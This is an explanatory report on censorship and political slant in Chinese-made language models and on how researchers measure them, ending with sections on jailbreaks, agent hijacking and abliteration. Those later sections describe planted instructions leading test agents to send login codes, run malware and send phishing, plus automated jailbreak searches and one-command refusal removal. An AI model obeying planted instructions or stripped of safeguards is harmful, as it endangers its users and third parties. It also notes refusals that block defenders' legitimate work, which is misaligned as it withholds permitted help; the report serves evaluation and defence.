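*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), from David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University, examined this pattern in 300 replies from the 70-billion-weight Llama model distilled from R1. Half of the replies were refusals, and 96% of those refusals had an empty trace. But only 60% of the replies with empty traces were refusals. The others included short, harmless answers and longer ones that followed the party's position. Promptfoo's shortcut would therefore catch nearly every refusal, but it could also count some harmless replies as censored.

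The team then forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, to test whether skipping it caused refusals. The model refused three, including one about types of tea. Skipped reasoning is a good sign of censorship in this model, but it rarely causes a refusal by itself.

### Getting a model to list what it avoids

In *Auditing AI Bias*, a post published eleven days after R1's release, Rager and Bau (2025) tried to get the model itself to list the topics it censors, since a tester's own list of sensitive questions reveals only the censorship the tester already suspects. They asked about Tiananmen, started the model's reasoning trace with a sentence in which it recalled that its training had told it to avoid certain points, and let it fill in the points. In English, it listed the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and several independence movements, including those of Tibet and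 Taiwan. In Chinese, it gave broader categories, such as any misconduct by the government or the Communist Party.

This is suggestive, but a model can produce such a list by guessing. Many texts online discuss what China censors, and the question about Tiananmen had already pointed the model towards the subject. Rager and Bau warned that they did not yet fully understand how the lists related to the model's behaviour.

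Their later method deals with this by testing every item on the list. It works in a loop:

1. The program gives the model a starting term, at first just "a sensitive topic", and begins the reply so that the model has to continue with a list of forbidden subjects. It keeps the first ten.
2. It translates any Chinese terms into English and removes those that are too similar to terms it has already found.
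3. For each new term, it has the model write six requests on the subject and then answer them, without any inserted text. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half, the term counts as refused.
4. It picks one of the refused terms at random and starts again from there.

The third step separates subjects the model only names from subjects it refuses. The fourth lets the search spread to subjects the researchers hadn't thought of.

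Rager and colleagues first tested the method on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers have published its safety training data. That data covers 36 kinds of request that Tulu should decline, so the researchers could check the method's results against it. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the method found 30 of the 36, according to the paper's breakdown by category (its abstract says 31). Asking Tulu directly what it refuses found 28, with fewer prompts.

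Asking the distilled DeepSeek model directly did not bring up the politically sensitive subjects, but the new method did. The model refused requests in all eleven political categories the paper compared, including human rights, protests, the Chinese political system and COVID-19. Meta's Llama 3.3, the comparison model, refused none of those. Both models refused requests about weapons, fraud and violence, as most chat models do.

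This result is hard to reconcile with R1dacted, which found that what appears to be the same 70-billion-weight model censored only 0.15% of prompts. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The two teams used different questions and definitions of a refusal, and they may have started the reasoning trace differently, which can change the outcome a great deal. Until someone runs both tests under the same conditions, the evidence for censorship is much stronger for the full R1 than for its distilled versions.

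The method can't show whether a developer trained a refusal deliberately or the model generalised it from other training, because that would require the training data. It also tests only for refusals, so it would miss slanted answers and the insecure code that the security firm CrowdStrike later reported R1 writing when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

### R1 1776, the retrained version

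Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained the censorship out of R1's published weights and released the new weights as R1 1776 for anyone to download. On the accompanying page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to find prompts about them, selected 40,000, and discarded any that contained personal information. It then prepared factual answers, with reasoning in R1's style, and trained R1 further on these prompts and answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* notes that Perplexity didn't disclose where the answers and reasoning came from.

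To check the result, Perplexity put together more than 1,000 test prompts in several languages, and human annotators and AI models judged whether each reply was evasive or censored. They found no censorship in R1 1776, but judged about 85% of the original R1's replies and 73% of DeepSeek-V3's to be evasive or censored. On four standard tests of language and mathematics, R1 1776 scored almost the same as the original R1. The largest drop was from 80.96% to 79.8%, on a set of competition maths problems.

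The match with Promptfoo's 85% is probably a coincidence, since o3-mini censored about 1% of Perplexity's prompts and around 83% of Promptfoo's. The figure for V3 is also far above the 13.4% in R1dacted. Perplexity's judges counted evasive answers, which may explain some of the gap, but a gap this large is another reason to be wary of any single percentage for a model's censorship. Perplexity chose both the training subjects and the test, so its check was likely to miss anything it hadn't thought of.

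Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their prompts to R1 1776 and found no refusals or canned statements. For 600 of the prompts, two OpenAI models compared its answers with those of the original R1, which the team had induced to reason first. One rated the original's answer more factual 58% of the time, and the other 62.5%. In one case, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. The judge correctly marked both claims as false. The comparison is weak evidence that retraining made R1 less accurate, because AI models did the judging and the team was testing its own technique against R1 1776. The results do show that a model can stop refusing and still give wrong answers.

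The Bau lab found that some of the censorship could come back after quantization, a common way to save memory by rounding a model's weights. It tested 16-bit and 8-bit versions of Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, a smaller model distilled from R1 1776. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive subjects that the 16-bit version did not refuse. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version left its trace empty and replied that it could not answer.

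Rager and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Perplexity's own hosted service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the unrounded model during development but was serving customers the rounded one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. This fix may explain why Naseh and colleagues, who also used Perplexity's service, found no refusals, although they may have tested the larger model.

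One plausible explanation is that the retraining moved many weights only slightly, and rounding cancelled part of the change. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says other groups have removed R1's censorship by editing or compressing the weights directly, and that they also report that the model's benchmark scores largely held up. The Bau lab's result suggests that such claims need checking on the exact files people run. People who run large models at home usually download rounded copies because those fit on their hardware.

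## Political slant in models' answers

Users notice a refusal much more easily than a well-written answer that omits, softens or misstates the facts. When CBS News reporters asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models whether China has forced labour camps for Uyghurs, it replied that there were none and that Xinjiang has "vocational skills education and training centers". Governments, human rights groups and international bodies have found hundreds of thousands of people from the Muslim minority working against their will in factories surrounded by barbed wire, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

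R1 often censored itself in a form that software could recognise, such as a canned statement after an empty reasoning trace, but slanted answers have no such marker. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusals to slanted answers in Chinese models that interpret images.

### Measuring an answer that isn't a refusal

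Counting refusals takes little judgement. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu searched short Chinese replies for six phrases, such as "sorry" and "I cannot", to find refusals. The results matched human and AI raters' verdicts more than 90% of the time. Their check for false answers matched human judgement only 83% of the time, and it caught only answers that were completely wrong.

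Slant is even harder to measure, because someone has to decide what a fair answer would contain. In October 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests models, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions about China. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, counted an answer as leaning towards China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sided with government authority on a question of values. By that definition, even a true statement can count as slant if the Chinese government also makes it. Chinese models varied more than Ozerov thinks most people expect. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

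Researchers can ask matching questions about another country to see whether a model is cautious about all politics or only about China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States. R1's answers about China differed consistently from those of the comparison models, while its answers about the United States hardly differed. Most of the comparison models were Western, so the test measures how far a model's answers are from those of Western models, not how accurate they are.

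Researchers also ask models the same question in several languages. If a model gives the facts in English but withholds them in Chinese, missing knowledge can't explain the Chinese answer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate English answers to all 32 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong.

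Testers can also compare a reasoning model's reasoning trace with its final answer. All these designs produce far more text than people can read, so most teams have other AI models grade it. The graders may also be slanted, so teams usually compare a sample of their grades with human ones.

### False answers to 145 questions

Pan and Xu based their 145 questions on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

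BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The results on accuracy are less clear-cut. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. DeepSeek's rate was the highest, at about 22%, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8.32%, fell within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. Pan and Xu left Llama out of this comparison because it sometimes replied in English. The test could also miss slant, since an answer that called Gao Yu a journalist and justified her arrest could pass.

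The false answers took several forms. One Chinese model disputed the question, replying that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another described the government's management of the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall. A third called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That last answer might not be censorship, because models invent details about people they have little information about. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish invention from suppression.

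The researchers also queried the models through APIs, so their figures may not match what people see in the companies' own apps. When they tested by hand, Ernie Bot sometimes erased a whole conversation after a sensitive prompt. Their counts don't include these erasures.

### What R1's reasoning contains and its answers drop

In the audit by Qiu and colleagues, 72 of R1's answers left out a subject that its reasoning trace had discussed. As a control, the team asked R1 about 20 topics unrelated to China, including the US Capitol riot, the 9/11 attacks and internet censorship in Iran. R1 did not leave out the subject in any of those answers.

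R1 did so most often on the legal system, on politics and ideology, and on history, and never on technology or the environment. The prompts it evaded mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerated many complaints but removed posts that might lead to street protests.

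Because an answer can keep the key terms and still leave out the substance, Qiu and colleagues also compared the wording of R1's answers with what its reasoning traces should have led to. They gave each trace to DeepSeek-V3 as a prompt and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have written. On topics about specific events, V3's replies often included words that R1's answers lacked, such as "facts" and "transparency". On broader issues, R1 used "innovation" more often than V3 on 49 topics and less often on 17. "Innovation" is among the 500 most common words in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, so the team thought R1's heavier use of it might be a trace of propaganda.

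This second comparison is much weaker evidence than the count of 72. R1 normally writes its trace and answer in one continuous pass, without V3, and V3 was responding to working notes instead of the user's question. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "dimension", "core" and "objective", which look more like habits of style than political content. "Innovation" is also common in ordinary Chinese writing about policy.

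Comparing the trace with the answer also can't detect a slant that is present from the start of the reasoning, because the answer shares it. The audit's results on history suggest this problem. About a quarter of the historical prompts triggered censorship, yet R1's answers on history stayed close to V3's versions. One explanation Qiu and colleagues offer is that the trace had already drifted from the question, and both answers followed it.

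### CAISI's count of misleading claims

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured how often models repeat particular claims made by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025 by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, compared DeepSeek's R1, its updated version R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI, which also tested security and performance, reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American ones.

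The test had 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI compared each answer with party talking points it had flagged in advance and counted how many the answer agreed with. The ratio of four can make such agreement seem more common than it was. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for V3.1 as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese.

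The Chinese government would reject many of the flags, starting with those on Taiwan and Xinjiang. A neutral historian might accept most of them but dispute some, because a talking point can be accurate as far as it goes and still mislead by what it leaves out, and deciding when it does is a judgement. CAISI made that judgement as part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". Every question was about China, so the test couldn't measure how often American models repeat their own government's claims. The finding may still be right, and Pan and Xu, who work at universities, also found a gap between DeepSeek and American models. But the "four times" figure compares the models on one side's list of disputed claims.

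In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot had released on 6 November, with an expanded set of questions. It published the results five weeks after the release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the score as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answers align with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with those from September, because the questions and the flagged claims had changed.

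Different definitions of political slant can produce very different totals. In 2026 the German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and checked whether each answer was balanced. According to the Czech site Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), only 17% to 41% of answers were balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. A model that says almost nothing can avoid every claim on CAISI's list and still fail Aleph Alpha's test.

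### Models from other countries

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested whether slant is unique to Chinese models, using a question with no particular connection to China. The researchers asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They counted Google's Gemini twice, once with its default safety filters and once with as many as possible switched off. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% didn't match the person.

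Models often refused more questions about people from their developer's country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused the most questions about people born in Russia, and both had very high refusal rates in Russian. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. With its default filters on, Gemini refused more than any other Western model, especially about people from the United States and other developed countries. The reasons for refusing may differ, but they can't be determined from the refusal counts. Google's filters may reflect caution about elections or defamation, whereas China's rules explicitly protect the ruling system.

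Noels and colleagues also measured omissions. They had another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, check each answer for points such as accusations of war crimes or credit for advancing human rights. They counted an omission when a model left out a point that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Anthropic's Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan had the highest omission rates. For 9% of 310 figures from developed countries other than the United States, GPT-4o left out a crime that most of the other models mentioned.

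These figures show that omission isn't confined to Chinese models, but they are a poor guide to which models are worst. Claude, YandexGPT and Wenxiaoyan also wrote some of the shortest answers, and a short answer leaves more out whatever its politics. Most of the panel was Western, so a point that only Chinese models mentioned could never reach 80%. The numbers for China are also small, as only nine of 57 Chinese-born figures had any agreed accusation of a crime in English. The most suggestive result is that Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often omitted things about them, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed.

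Western models can repeat Chinese official positions too. A team including Hannah Waight published *State media control influences large language models* in *Nature* in 2026. Prospect's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* reports that the team found government-sponsored propaganda in the output of every kind of model it examined, including Claude, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama. The effect was strongest when the researchers prompted the models in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters and therefore tokens with Chinese, and to some extent in English.

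American models have a domestic slant as well. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) cites a growing body of research that finds left-leaning answers in language models. It compares the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's post-trained version, and concludes that post-training made the model neutral on the surface but left the partisan structure underneath intact.

### Post-training or training text

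Chinese developers have a legal reason to shape political answers deliberately. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, and government teams audit how models respond to politically sensitive questions. But a developer could also produce a slanted model unintentionally, by training it on text from a country where censors have deleted one side's account of events. Most people could not tell from the answers whether the slant was deliberate.

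If the training text alone caused the slant, it should appear mainly in Chinese and affect any model trained on Chinese web pages, wherever its developer is based. If post-training caused it, the slant should be concentrated in models from companies subject to the rules and on the subjects the rules cover.

Pan and Xu's results favour post-training as the explanation for why Chinese models refuse more often than American ones. All the models they compared refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if Chinese models were just less capable or reflected different customer tastes. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested in a version from before the 2023 rules, refused least, but it is a single case, and they suggest its academic origins might also explain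 its openness. They describe their study as observational and don't claim that regulation caused the differences.

Those tests relied mainly on refusals, however, which a model is unlikely to learn from reading newspapers. There is stronger evidence that training text contributes to slant in the answers models do give. Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state media documents were more than ten times as common in training collections as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Chinese regulators are not involved in the post-training of Claude or Llama, so the propaganda in their Chinese answers must have come largely from the training text. In languages with little other writing online, state media can make up a large share of that text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as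 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

*Detection Is Cheap* reports a human review of 128 Chinese-language answers, 32 from each of four models. Reviewers found party propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's, and factual errors in 34% of DeepSeek's. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. The refusals point to post-training. The propaganda could come from Chinese web text, the developer's Chinese training examples, or both, since each would push a model toward the same framing.

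Inspecting the weights can show how a model produces slant. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal activations of different models to find patterns that one has and another lacks. It identifies a pattern in R1 and another in Qwen3 that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government, and sets out 30 neutral questions, on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, to measure how altering the pattern changes the answers. This does not settle where a model learned the slant, because such a pattern could have formed in either stage of training.

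Nous Research, a Texas AI company, trained Qwen3.8-27B on about 53 million more tokens. By its own evaluation, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, Cybernews reported in *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*. The company, which had a new model to promote, concluded that the slant had been "applied late" and was "thin". But a small amount of further training can override behavior learned at any stage of training, so the ease of removal is weak evidence of where the slant came from.

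A more direct test would put the same questions to a model's base and post-trained versions, as *The Neutral Mask* did with Llama. Some Chinese developers publish both versions, including Moonshot with Kimi K2. For R1, the closest evidence is its difference from DeepSeek-V3 in *R1dacted*, though that test concerned refusals and canned statements.

In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment*, a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service didn't show the deviation on Chinese subjects that DeepSeek's R1 did. But DeepSeek's service doesn't seem to be the only source of the slant, because other testers got R1's canned statements without using DeepSeek's servers. Amazon may run the model with different settings or instructions, which a tester using a hosted copy can't easily check.

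### Whether slant passes to a model trained on DeepSeek's output

American companies sometimes distil a large Chinese model into a smaller model of their own. In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company, published a test of whether the smaller model inherits the larger model's political slant. Albergotti (2026) reported the results in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, on the news site Semafor. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, gave further details in *Show HN*, posted on the technology forum Hacker News under the name cgorlla.

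CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to handle finance problems, then gave the models 152 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was about China and the other was about a similar subject elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to models, blocked some of the prompts, so CTGT ran the weights on its own machines. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely (0.948) with 96 scores given by people.

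On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese prompts differed by 45.45 points. Every model that CTGT had trained on DeepSeek's output had a gap within one point of the original American model's. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of them, while the trained model described "internment-type facilities".

The result wasn't entirely predictable, though several Hacker News readers thought it was obvious because the training data was all about finance and contained nothing sensitive about China. In earlier experiments on what researchers call subliminal learning, a model that favored owls generated only sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. That happened only when the two models shared a starting point, which gpt-oss and DeepSeek don't. Gorlla said he had expected the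 result and wanted data to support it.

CTGT tested one pairing of teacher and base model, and it had an interest in the outcome. It builds custom models for financial firms, some of which have avoided models derived from Chinese ones for fear of inheriting their censorship. However, CTGT says it doesn't use Chinese models in the ones it sells. It published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the work.

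The distillation experiment in R1dacted found the opposite of CTGT's result when the training data included even a few canned answers about Taiwan. A company that trains an American model on DeepSeek's answers to finance questions therefore has little reason to expect political slant, but one that includes questions about current affairs should check. CTGT's result also doesn't cover products built directly on Chinese weights, such as Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, which is based on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Gorlla thinks slant is most likely to pass from a Chinese teacher to a Chinese base model, and CTGT plans to test that next with Qwen.

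## Jailbreaks and agent hijacking in DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models

DeepSeek-R1 avoided questions about Tiananmen Square, but it answered almost every harmful request that testers made using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as email or a command line, have a related weakness called agent hijacking. Someone hides instructions in a message, document or web page that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task.

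A person who jailbreaks a model wants the harmful answer, and any victim is someone else, whereas the victim of a hijacking is usually the person running the agent. This difference matters for open-weight models because whoever runs a downloaded copy can also change it.

### What the tests count

The simplest jailbreak test measures the share of harmful requests a model answers with and without a jailbreak. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a list of 30 cyberattack requests. Each stated a malicious purpose outright, because people who defend computer systems routinely do much of the same work as attackers. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the result for the most effective one. AI graders judged whether the answers complied fully.

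Because a jailbroken model may comply and still write nothing useful, CAISI also measured the percentage of each request's relevant keywords that appeared in the answer. Its biology test didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so a detailed but wrong answer would count against a model as much as a correct one.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all these measures but be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also gives models credit for answering harmless requests.

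In a hijacking test, researchers give an agent an ordinary job and plant an instruction in the data it has to read. CAISI runs agents in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and counts how often they carry out the planted task. Planted tasks have included sending a login code to a stranger and running a program from an untrusted address.

### Why rates from different tests can't be compared

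Test results depend heavily on the attacks used, so a low success rate can reflect weak attacks rather than a robust model. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model that was then among the hardest to hijack. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time.

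Repetition matters too, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. CAISI tried attacks on five planted tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If an attack has a probability *p* of working each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If every attempt had the same 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The measured average after 25 attempts was only 80% because attacks succeeded far more often on some tasks than on others. The tasks also ranged in seriousness from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, but the average counts them equally.

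*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of closed models, found that the models ranked differently in single-message tests than in tests that continued over several messages.

Open-weight and closed models are also hard to compare. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report tested the safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the companies' filters on, as the public gets them. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, as someone hosting their own copy might run them. The results show what each kind of user is likely to get, but not how much of the difference comes from the models' training.

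Some closed models are also vulnerable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much it would cost an attacker to reliably break a model's safeguards. Of the four models tested at launch, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break.

### DeepSeek from R1 to V4 Pro

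On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1's safeguards. Cisco drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours, and used a program to search for jailbreaks. The program succeeded on all 50, for less than $50 in total. The sample was small, but if the true success rate were 94%, all 50 would succeed only about one time in twenty.

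OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26% of the requests in the same test, according to Fortune (2025). Commenters on Cisco's post pointed out that Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o did little better than R1. R1 had the worst result, but other models, including closed ones, also had weak safeguards.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have compromised R1's safety. Cisco's experiment didn't test this, and one reader offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safeguards. Cisco also sells protection for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

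Eight months later, CAISI tested jailbreaks in the same evaluation that counted Chinese Communist Party talking points. According to NIST's summary, R1-0528, the updated R1, was the most secure DeepSeek model tested, but it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique. The American reference models answered 8%. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the weights locally, so the DeepSeek results don't reflect any filter in the company's own service.

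The US government had an interest in this result, as it did in the political one. But selectively chosen requests are unlikely to explain a gap of 86 percentage points, and Cisco's earlier test also found very weak safeguards in R1.

CAISI also reported that agents based on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. TechRepublic gives absolute rates for one task, in which the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and the American models did so in 4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about three attempts to succeed against R1 and 25 against the American models. Sending another email costs almost nothing, so even a 4% rate is a problem for an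 agent that reads mail from strangers.

CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, covered capability and cost but not safeguards. Later that month, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model still worked on V4 Pro.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July but includes a stock-market figure from 17 July, so it probably came out at least a month after the model. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, with the weights rounded to the same precision that Z.ai appears to use for its customers.

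GLM-5.2 did better than R1. It refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective public jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against its agents. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. In this part of the test, which covered only one planted task, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of attack than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

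Its record on sensitive biology questions was weaker. It answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models did, and in greater detail.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model never refused, over as many as 300 messages per task. The tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request isn't openly malicious. The 30 requests alone would have suggested that GLM-5.2 was well protected against misuse by hackers.

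It is debatable whether a model should refuse to build exploits, because defenders also build them to find out how serious a flaw is. According to CBS News, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked Hugging Face's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack, and it used open-weight models to help investigate. Refusals that depend on the wording of a request inconvenience honest defenders and do little to stop attackers who word their requests carefully.

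Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The assessment gives no jailbreak or hijacking rate. The hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run.

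The institutes also tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards would have done little to stop an attacker, but the model was less capable than the best closed models with their filters off.

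Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August after delaying it two weeks for extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The newspaper reports that the security research firm Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated attacks, and that the model refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of the attacks at least once.

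Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result supports the conclusion that GLM-5.3 does little to resist offensive cyber work. The figures don't show that Z.ai's safeguards got worse after GLM-5.2, because CAISI and Anthropic used different attacks and requests.

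### Removing refusals from the weights

All the results so far come from models with their original weights. CAISI describes its GLM-5.2 safeguard results as a "lower bound" on the ease of misuse because they measure only what prompting can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also remove the refusals by abliteration or further training, and CAISI did not test models altered this way.

Anthropic found that the unaltered GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After abliteration, its refusal rate fell to 6%, and that of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash fell to 14%. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the altered GLM-5.3 could still do most of its normal tasks. Tom's Hardware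 notes that few people have the hardware to run a model of that size. This is less of an obstacle for a well-funded group, which can rent the machines.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation, found a similar effect in a much smaller model. It tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, and scored each from 0 to 100 on how consistently it refused. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and an abliterated version scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Unaltered open-weight and closed models had similar scores, but every abliterated model failed.

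Models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed are easy to find. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study by the security firm 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies.

Most people who alter models don't redistribute them. Others copy the altered models into new formats and post them under other accounts, and three accounts made 52% of all compressed copies. Deleting an original therefore does little to reduce supply. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, but Garcia and colleagues say other copies remain elsewhere.

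Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how the model works inside. A new tool then made this possible with a single command. The number of original altered models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338, and more than half of those published in early 2026 were made with the tool.

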